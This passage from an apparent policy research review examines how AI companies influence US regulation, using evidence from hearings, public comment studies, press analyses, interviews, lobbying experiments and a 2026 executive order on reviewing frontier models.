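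Leach coded the transcripts alone, so there is no check on whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way. Leach was looking from the start for ideas that rested on familiar visions of progress or on industry's version of the public interest, and doesn't count how often each account appeared or was disputed. The quotations are good evidence that both executives and senators used these arguments, but they only weakly support the claim that the arguments dominated 15 hours of discussion.

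The legal scholar Ari Waldman, whose work Leach draws on, studied privacy more systematically, reviewing more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings held between 2015 and 2020. Waldman found that at every one, executives had presented privacy as a matter of individual choice and control. A researcher could do the same for AI by listing the arguments in advance, having two people code every hearing, and including the hearings at which no company appeared.

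### When the chair changes

Companies also adapt their message to the politicians they are addressing. In 2023 Altman called for licensing at a hearing chaired by a Democrat. In 2025 he testified at a Senate hearing led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, who called standards a "code word for regulation". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Altman suggested that industry could be trusted to work out the right standards and guardrails by itself.

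Perhaps Altman had always preferred this and could now admit it, or perhaps competition with China had changed OpenAI's view. Either way, his public position changed after the committee became more willing to hear it. When senators and executives use the same phrases, the executives may have learned them from the senators.

Counting company witnesses can also miss arguments that companies favour. In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee debated preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for this in the spring. The Republicans' three witnesses came from the R Street Institute, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. They argued for preemption to keep states from stifling innovation. Adam Thierer of R Street set out options that included a general moratorium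 on state AI rules and a narrower ban on state regulation of frontier models.

Leach's method would count no industry witnesses on the Republican side of that hearing. Treating the three as spokesmen for OpenAI would be just as wrong, because people who favour small government have their own reasons for disliking fifty sets of AI rules. The companies had allies they did not need to persuade, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying.

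### Who brings evidence when anyone may write

A committee chooses its witnesses, but anyone may submit written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. If information capture works through these comments, most of the technical material in them should come from companies.

Tran and colleagues studied 40 federal consultations about AI, run by ten agencies, that had each led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They collected 13,698 comments, including 146 that the agencies had not published and that they obtained through freedom of information requests. They then removed supplementary attachments, duplicates from organised campaigns and everything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of the comments removed for being too short.

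A language model then picked out the citations in the remaining comments. In 101 comments that the researchers had marked by hand, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the citations, and about 80 per cent of what it picked out was correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments.

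Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would partly measure length. The researchers therefore estimated how many sources each type of commenter cited in a comment of the same length. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are mostly small but occasionally very large. The model also gave each organisation and each consultation its own baseline, so a firm that answered ten consultations in the same style would not count as ten separate pieces of evidence about businesses.

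The table gives the estimated ratios. The last column applies them to the model's estimate for a business, about four sources in a comment of typical length.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited relative to a business | Approximate number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 9 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9 |
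| University | 2.40 | 10 |

The differences among the bottom four rows are not statistically significant, so their order means little. The gap between those four and businesses is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did, and civil society organisations cited them at more than three times the business rate. Businesses cited mostly websites, which could be anything from news stories to company blog posts. A typical business comment cited about 17 research articles and six legal sources for every hundred websites.

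Tran and colleagues doubt that information capture happens through comments alone, and the pattern behind their doubt appears even without adjusting for length. Businesses sent more comments than any other group, but the analysis of cited research includes about 750 citations from them and about 1,300 from civil society organisations.

### Why fewer footnotes may not mean less influence

Wagner's theory is about volume, but the regression holds comment length constant, so the ratios in the table cannot show whether companies write longer comments than campaigners do. The researchers also excluded secondary attachments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put 300 pages of data. That exclusion probably makes little difference, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and most of the extra files were duplicates or reprints.

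The "business" category covers every kind of firm, from chip makers to small start-ups. The few frontier developers can account for only a few of the 709 business comments, and Tran and colleagues give no separate estimate for them. A hospital software company that cites few sources may know no more about frontier models than the agency does.

A comment that cites no sources can still give an agency information that nobody else could provide. Suppose an agency asks how often a model's safeguards fail. A university team has to cite published tests because it cannot see the company's internal ones. The developer can write, without citing a source, that its safeguards failed in 2 per cent of trials. The developer's comment would rank as poorly documented in this study, and the agency could not check the figure against any reference. It might still be the most influential comment the agency receives.

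Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms speak from experience while their associations make the legal argument. If so, a company that cites four sources in its own comment may also be paying for an association's comment that cites seven. Universities and campaigners would still cite more research than firms and associations taken together, but their overall lead would be smaller.

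The study also found that just over half of organisations cited their own work at least once, and businesses were not unusual in this. But 38 organisations, the top 5 per cent, made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. An agency that wants to avoid relying on a few organisations would do better to look for these heavy self-citers than to discount all comments from industry.

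When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of those citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. The figure was 48.6 per cent for civil society organisations and 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI. They made up about 42 per cent of all the research cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter once the model allowed for length and for the habits of particular organisations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but this contradicts the paper's data. About 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities.

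Tran and colleagues borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker brings in evidence that keeps more options open. They see businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because the latter cite every type of source heavily. Their data cannot show this, because they did not record which policies the comments favoured or what each citation was for. A campaign group can cite many sources that all support the policy it already wanted. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the capacity to broaden a debate.

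They also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the consultations have not led to one. Earlier research on American rulemaking in general is mixed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups to protect themselves in court while keeping their own policy. An agency can therefore discuss a company's comment at length without deferring to it.

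### Ten thousand letters about the AI Action Plan

Influence is hard to trace even when both the comments and the final policy are public, as the largest consultation on American AI policy shows. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House invited comments in February and published 10,068 of them in April.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to classify all of these letters and read 45 of them closely. They counted 16 letters from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group includes private individuals and universities, but also PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce. The researchers discarded another 485 letters as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

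One discarded letter called AI a huckster scam with no place in America's future. The researchers say they removed such comments because they offered nothing actionable, not because they disagreed with them. Tran and colleagues had similar reasons for dropping comments under two pages. These choices make sense for studying policy proposals, but they exclude many people who reject AI altogether, and a busy official sorting the same comments would probably exclude them too. People who want less AI have little to say about how the government should promote it, so the wording of an agency's question can exclude their view before any company comments.

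The large companies agreed that America should lead in AI and mostly agreed that regulation should be light. OpenAI asked Washington to override state laws and avoid a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". IBM wanted impact assessments to stay voluntary, and Google wanted rules proportionate to the risk of each use. Meta opposed export controls on models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, arguing that such controls would help China.

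Anthropic disagreed on several points. It asked for strict export controls, the preservation of the federal AI Safety Institute, and mandatory testing of powerful models if there was evidence that they posed serious national security risks. The government kept the institute under a new name but left testing voluntary. Meta and Anthropic wanted opposite things on exports, so almost any export policy would have matched some developer's request.

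*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to compare the topics in the letters from individuals, academics and companies with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less prominence to individuals' concerns.

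This evidence shows that the plan matches the companies' letters, but not why. Any plan for developing AI will share vocabulary with AI developers, whoever writes it. The administration had also announced its main priorities before the letters arrived, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that it was already committed to leading the global race in AI and sparing businesses needless burdens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their requests in terms of national security, and OpenAI's policy staff used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. Companies that know what a government wants to hear can write their requests to match, and their letters will then resemble the policy even if officials never read them.

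To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find something specific that was absent from the administration's earlier statements, appeared in a company's letter and then turned up in the plan. Officials could make this easier by explaining which comments changed their minds, but they seldom do. The political economist Susan Ariel Aaronson compared AI consultations in Australia (510 submissions), the United States (326) and Colombia (73). According to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers*, officials rarely showed whether or how the responses had affected their decisions. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that firms sent just under a quarter of the Australian responses and individuals more than a third. Readers can infer little about influence from those proportions without knowing how officials used the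 responses.

### Patterns in the news

Companies also reach officials through the press. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted companies most, and none of the 25 most quoted sources came from civil society. It cites another study of the *New York Times*, in which 67 per cent of quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Some of this gap arises because journalists writing about a new product naturally quote the company that made it. The paper also reports that press coverage presents industry insiders as experts and civil society representatives as sceptics.

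Their own study uses news articles for a different purpose, as a record of how companies try to influence regulation. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports and earlier research. They arrived at 27 patterns of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they oversee
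- market influence, such as a dominant firm setting the standards for everyone else
- evasion of the law
- influence over public debate and research

They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles and found 249 instances, most commonly of influence over public debate and evasion of the law. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments used to justify the companies' position. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Officials adopted the industry's framing most often in articles that also appealed to competitiveness.

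The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection its members had built up while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods that covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To find these, the team started with about 24,600 search results, kept only those from Reuters, and filtered the headlines for company names and words such as "antitrust", "policy" and "rule", which left 683 articles. The team judged 181 of them relevant from their headlines and sampled 75 of those.

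Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The difference comes from how the articles were selected, not from how the companies behaved. People interested in capture had saved the articles in the experts' collection, while Reuters mostly reports announcements, lawsuits and summits.

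The Reuters sample does not measure how common capture is. The team chose articles from periods when governments were negotiating rules, with headlines that mentioned companies or regulation, so finding corporate influence in 64 of 75 is unsurprising. The figure might have been much lower in a quiet month. But the news probably misses most of the calls officials make to companies for advice, just as lobbying filings do. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes.

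The finding of growth over time has the same problem. Articles from the two earlier periods contained about two patterns each, and those from around the Paris summit in early 2025 contained about three. Companies may have become more aggressive, but the news in those months also covered a new American president with close ties to technology executives. The samples of 26, 16 and 33 articles are too small to distinguish a trend from a change in subject.

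Identifying the patterns also takes judgement. Two annotators read each article separately. Their lists of patterns matched exactly in 21 of the 100 articles, partly overlapped in 44 and had no overlap in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one annotator had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion can produce a careful final list, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team would have reached a total other than 249.

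Some of the patterns fall far short of capture by Carpenter's standard. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed the law. "Playing victim" covers companies complaining in public about unfair rules, which any citizen may do. "Hyping technologies" means promoting AI's abilities without evidence, and annotators must judge whether a forecast was reasonable before anyone knows whether it came true.

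The list is more useful as a guide to investigating particular cases. If a ministry weakens a draft law, an investigator might use the 27 patterns to check who met the minister, who holds shares, who paid for the studies in the impact assessment and which arguments appeared in the press that month. Birhane and colleagues go further and urge policymakers to treat capture by AI companies as an emergency. They may be right, but the sample cannot establish this because it provides no evidence of frequency or effect.

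### Invited and uninvited voices

Companies are most prominent in hearings and the press, where others choose who speaks. Executives had five of the nine seats at the Senate's general hearings on AI rules, and journalists quoted technology companies far more than they quoted the companies' critics. In written comments, which anyone could submit, the large technology companies sent 16 of 10,068 letters, and businesses cited fewer sources per comment than universities and campaigners did.

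Business comments may lack citations because companies that can get a meeting have less need to write a well-documented letter. A professor with no access to the White House has to make the argument on paper and can use footnotes to gain credibility. A chief executive already has credibility, because senators believe, often correctly, that no one else knows as much about the company's models. If this explanation is right, the lack of citations is a sign of the companies' influence.

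Less troubling explanations are possible. Committees invite executives partly because they can be questioned in public, and a senator who wants to know what OpenAI plans to do has to ask the company. Academics cite heavily out of habit, whatever the subject of their letters. No one has followed the same organisations across hearings, written comments and the press to see whether those with the most access document their claims the least.

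The 40 consultations that Tran and colleagues collected would be a good way to check whether agencies defer to companies. In some of them, a company probably made an unsourced claim while a university or campaign group submitted published evidence against it. If agencies generally adopted the company's version in those cases without giving a reason, that would be much better evidence of deference than any count of witnesses, citations or headlines. If they generally sided with the published evidence, the companies' prominence at hearings would matter less than it seems to.

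## Interviews with insiders and experiments on legislators

Hearing transcripts and comment letters record what companies told officials, but not what the officials thought of it. To find out, some researchers have interviewed people who work close to AI policy, and others have sent legislators information and observed how they responded. The interviews are directly about AI companies, while most of the experiments involve state legislators and subjects other than AI.

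### What insiders described

Wei and colleagues conducted what appears to be the first interview study of regulatory capture in American policy on general-purpose AI. Wei held all 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They found people through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with a range of political outlooks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

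Only two of the interviews were with people from government, one current and one former congressional staffer. Five were with academics and other researchers, six with American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with European organisations. No interviewee worked for a regulator. Most of these experts therefore watch officials and try to influence them, but don't make the decisions.

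Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The six most common answers follow.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or promoting those who already agree | 10 |
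| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the favourable parts | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, shared events, close ties to journalists | 7 |

The experts chose from a list, so a high count means that many informed people recognise a channel, not that it has changed more policy than the others.

The interviewees' descriptions are more useful than the counts. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy while relying on the military's own statistics. An expert at a technical research organisation thought the appearance of industry consensus had the most influence, because "governments are often very deferential to industry". Trade associations can create that appearance even when a few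 large members wrote the position.

The staffer also said that giving congressional offices more technical experts sometimes makes the strictest regulation less likely, which complicates the usual advice to hire more of them. The experts may have absorbed the industry's outlook or seen that a strict proposal would not work.

Interviewees thought some channels of influence were weak. Only one mentioned information overload, the problem Wagner described, citing the many industry comments on a NIST framework for managing AI risk. This fits Tran and colleagues' doubts about capture through comments. Interviewees thought officials admired the companies' expertise or, as one put it, wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO", but none suggested that regulators identify with AI companies in the way Kwak described in finance.

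Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, for example by exempting particular companies or moving duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. Only three discussed Stigler's worry that large firms use strict rules to keep out rivals, and one of them thought it did not apply when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Some worried that rules would serve one goal at the expense of others. But the experts proposed 14 goals for regulation, and apart from preventing harm, none came up in more than seven interviews. People who disagree about the purpose of the rules will also disagree about whether companies have diverted them from it.

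Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were worried by how much influence it had.

The interviewees could not know what a senator would have done without the company's briefing, or what the companies privately intended, since none of them worked for a developer at the time. Wei and colleagues also did not examine how industry influence might benefit the public, so their study cannot show whether that influence does more harm than good. The study describes early 2024, before the American testing centre had signed its first agreements with developers and before the large AI election funds existed.

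### Whom officials consult

The obvious next step would be to ask a large sample of officials whom they trust on AI. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 included closely related questions but did not include this one.

The consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day, most often for background research. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the House of Representatives has bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, which is designed to refuse political requests.

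An official who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is consulting a product of the companies that the regulation would apply to. The survey covered topics in general, so it does not show how many officials do this. There is also no evidence that chatbots favour their makers' policies. But a developer's judgement could reach officials this way without appearing in any lobbying return.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked Washington to override state AI laws, but most congressional aides had not adopted that position. In a survey reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57 per cent of aides preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. The word "reasonable" made that option more appealing. Many aides are also new to their subjects. The average age of congressional staff is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies'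 *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it abolished the office in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

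Evidence from Europe is thinner. *Regulating Reality* (2025) draws partly on interviews with ten policymakers, four of them in Europe, but the interviews covered AI-generated images and video and how to disclose them, not whose advice the policymakers took. One of the European experts in Wei's study said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Frequent meetings are better evidence of access than of trust. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), a set of portraits based on questionnaires, includes a policymaker at an AI research institute who regularly deals with non-profits, academics and foundations and does not mention companies. This is only one person, however, and such contacts are to be expected in that job.

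### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Interviews cannot show whether lobbying changes votes, partly because lobbyists choose whom to talk to. Hall and Deardorff argued that lobbyists spend much of their time with allies, so a legislator who met an AI company and then voted its way may have intended to vote that way all along. If a researcher instead chooses at random which legislators receive a message, those who receive it and those who don't will on average be alike in everything else, including convictions that nobody has measured. Any later difference between the two groups then comes from the message or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

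Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, used this method to study AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021 to invite them to a webinar. The email had six versions. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank.

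Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone in the office clicked on the material or registered for or attended the webinar. Facts raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group and stories by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show which worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either kind of message.

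Legislators also responded equally to economic and ethical messages, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The argument about competing with China, which executives often made in the Senate, was not especially persuasive to state legislators in 2021, though it might be more so now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026) examines how a bipartisan subject can become partisan, partly through a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. The respondents were fewer than 2 per cent of all state legislators, so the survey is a rough guide to what the rest think.

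Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which suggests that writing to legislators early is an advantage. But well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than poorly staffed ones, so the legislators who most needed the information were less likely to look at it.

The experiment is the best evidence on agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees named most often, and it shows that a think tank can attract legislators' attention to AI with a single email. However, every email came from the same sender, and a legislator can read a story and then ignore it. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five email trials on substance use that had similar findings about stories, but those trials also measured only attention.

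### Lobbyists and a legislative staffer

To test whether information changes legislators' positions, the political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment in a state legislature in which a lottery decided which legislators received research on which bills (*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, 2018). In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes meeting about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest. The information raised the number of legislators who publicly sponsored a bill by 60 per cent over the usual rate, or about five percentage points. Support fell for one bill on which the research was critical, so legislators responded to the findings and not only to the attention the bills received.

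Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, then tested whether lobbyists could do the same, using four experiments with three real lobbyists who had good relationships with legislators. The first took place in a southern state with few legislative staff. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's own staff gave others the same information. The other three took place in a well-staffed northern legislature, where representatives of colleges sent legislators research about education funding and the researchers checked whether legislators tweeted their support.

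| Experiment | Who lobbied | Support measured by | Control group | Lobbyist | Staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate | Sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| North, 2016 | College's own lobbyist | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| North, 2017 | College's own lobbyist | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| North, 2018 | President of a trade association | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | – |

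The lobbyists' information did not increase support in any of the four. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists but can be persuaded by the same information from a nonpartisan staffer.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. By chance, the staffer's briefings covered two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduced the staffer's apparent effect from over 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about minus 2 points to plus 10. The adjusted estimate for the advocate was minus 1.2, with a standard error of 2.1, so the gap between the two could also be due to chance. The case for the staffer depends heavily on Zelizer's earlier experiment with the same staffer in the same legislature a year before.

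The northern experiments also used a demanding measure, tweets about a budget item, which few legislators post whatever anyone sends them. In 2018, nobody in either group did. In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, the lobbyist asked everyone to tweet but sent the research only to some, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the research, not the effect of the request.

### Why insiders and experiments seem to disagree

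Interviewees named advocacy as an important channel in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews, yet three well-connected lobbyists failed to sway any legislators in experiments. One possible reason is that the lobbyists were seeking support for bills already drafted. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and writing the text, and when a lobbyist can win over the few members who decide whether a bill goes forward. Their northern experiments left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist could not risk leaving contact with them to random assignment. A frontier developer would also approach those leaders first.

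Where lobbying takes place may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislative staff raised their legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. Wei's interviewees also mentioned dinners, and one had attended some that stretched the limits on gifts. Donors also get meetings more easily, as Kalla and Broockman found in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, an experiment with 191 congressional offices.

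Legislators also influence each other. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, found that changing one member's mind can change other members' minds too. If a briefed legislator persuades a colleague in the control group, the experiment will understate the briefing's effect. This influence also means a company may need to convince only the two or three members whom everyone else trusts on AI, and an experiment that averages over a whole chamber could easily miss this.

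The insiders may also somewhat overestimate companies' influence, because they see a company meet a senator and later see a bill that suits it, but seldom hear about the meetings that changed nothing. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, and legislators have to ignore most of what so many people tell them.

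The null results are a good reason to doubt that companies routinely persuade undecided legislators with a briefing. They are much weaker evidence about agenda-setting or drafting, which happen before the stage that Camp and colleagues tested. They also concern colleges and veterans' groups, whose representatives legislators probably saw as lobbyists. Legislators may see a senior scientist from Anthropic or Google DeepMind more as they saw the staffer, as someone who has come to explain the facts.

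### How officials read evidence

Officials have to decide how much a new test result should change their minds, even if they trust nobody in particular. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied this question using aid programmes that aim to raise school enrolment. They studied 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

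Participants first estimated a programme's effect by spreading probability over a range of outcomes. They then saw invented study results, which the researchers had varied at random, and estimated again. The standard rule for learning from evidence, named after Thomas Bayes, is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the person's old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points and a study finds 4. If the official's belief and the study are equally precise, k is 1/2 and the new estimate is 3. If the study's margin of error is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, k falls to 1/5, and the new estimate is only 2.4. Someone who ignores the margin of error will move to 3 in both cases.

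The odds that participants moved more than halfway to a new result were about twice as high when it was better than they had expected. They also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though that finding was statistically weaker and depended on which answers Vivalt and Coville included. In nearly half the answers, the participant moved away from the evidence or overshot it, which did not fit the updating rule. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, although they knew less about the programmes. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they then learned.

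In a separate part of the study, participants divided real money between programmes. Wider margins of error lowered the share they gave to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, so they did take uncertainty into account when money was involved.

Vivalt and Coville estimate that, after six typical studies, these habits would lead a person to expect an effect about 9 per cent larger than the evidence justified, and to be too sure of it. A developer with good news would benefit without saying anything false. The same habits affect how officials read independent tests. When the British institute found that a preview of Mythos completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, the result was consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study judged precision better when they saw the number of observations than when they saw an equivalent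 margin of error, so it is probably better to report "three of ten" than "30 per cent".

### The same claim from a different speaker

None of these experiments tested whether officials find a claim more convincing when a frontier developer makes it. Camp and colleagues varied the speaker, but they compared a lobbyist with a staffer. In the other close test, reported in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between programmes with different features, which showed how much of one feature they would give up for another. If a local expert recommended a programme, they would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller. That is a larger effect than most such programmes achieve, so an adviser's standing can evidently outweigh measured results. But a local expert knows the place, while a developer knows its own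 product and has a stake in the decision.

A direct test would show officials and legislative staff statements about an AI model and randomly attribute each statement to the developer, a university group, a government testing body, or no named source. Half the statements would be reassuring, such as a claim that the model's safeguards blocked nearly all harmful requests in a test. The other half would be warnings. In Crawford and Sobel's communication model, an official should believe a company's warning more readily than its reassurance, because the warning goes against the company's interest. Officials who believed both equally would be trusting the company more than its incentives justify.

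The researchers would also need to distinguish deference from agreement. They could offer every participant a link to an independent test of the same claim and record who opened it before answering. Anyone who accepted the developer's statement without opening the test would have deferred to the company.

Falsely attributing a claim sent to public officials would be wrong, so each organisation would have to endorse the statement that carried its name. This limits the experiment to claims on which a developer and its independent critics agree, although disputed claims matter more. Past claims could help, because researchers already know whether some of them proved correct.

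The other difficulty is sample size. If 16 per cent of legislators would normally support a measure, as in the southern experiment, researchers would need about 940 legislators in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 21 per cent. Testing four speakers with two kinds of message would take eight groups, or about 7,500 people, slightly more than all the state legislators in the United States. Congress has only 535 members. Researchers could reduce the number needed by showing each person several statements from different speakers, much as each legislator chosen for a briefing in the southern experiment was briefed on four of the 16 bills. They could also ask for a probability instead of a yes or no.

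## The American review of frontier models in 2026

Nobody has run an experiment of that kind, but in 2026 the US government had to make a series of decisions about particular frontier models. Enough became public to examine, at most steps, who knew what, who made the decision, and whose information they relied on.

### A warning from the developer

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, posed too great a cybersecurity risk for general release. Mythos could find software weaknesses very quickly, which could help attackers exploit them. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. President Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints on his first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes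 how, fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

Officials learned of the danger from Anthropic, the company that had created it. Within a week, Britain's testing institute published its own result, so officials no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's account. The warning was also easier to believe than a reassurance would have been because it cost Anthropic sales, although calling a model too powerful to sell is also good advertising.

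Anthropic warned about cyberattacks, and the government later designed a review that measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review, though CAISI tests for biological dangers under its own agreements. Anthropic's announcement may have led to the focus on cyber capabilities, but American intelligence agencies worried about hacking long before Mythos and could have chosen that focus unprompted.

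On 4 May, reports emerged that the administration was considering some form of clearance for new models before release. CAISI announced its new testing agreements the next day, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

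### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

The May draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). The White House rejected the draft, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. That 60-day cut was about four-fifths of the 76-day cut those people had wanted.

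This is the closest the case comes to a measurable concession, but its cause is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade website, relays unconfirmed press reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the Trump adviser David Sacks lobbied the President before the White House pulled the draft. There were other pressures too. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting within the administration before the order appeared. Officials who already disliked heavy regulation also needed little persuading that three months was a long wait.

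The order reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required officials to develop a classified set of tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order does not list any company among those the director must consult.

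Officials also had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Trump expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

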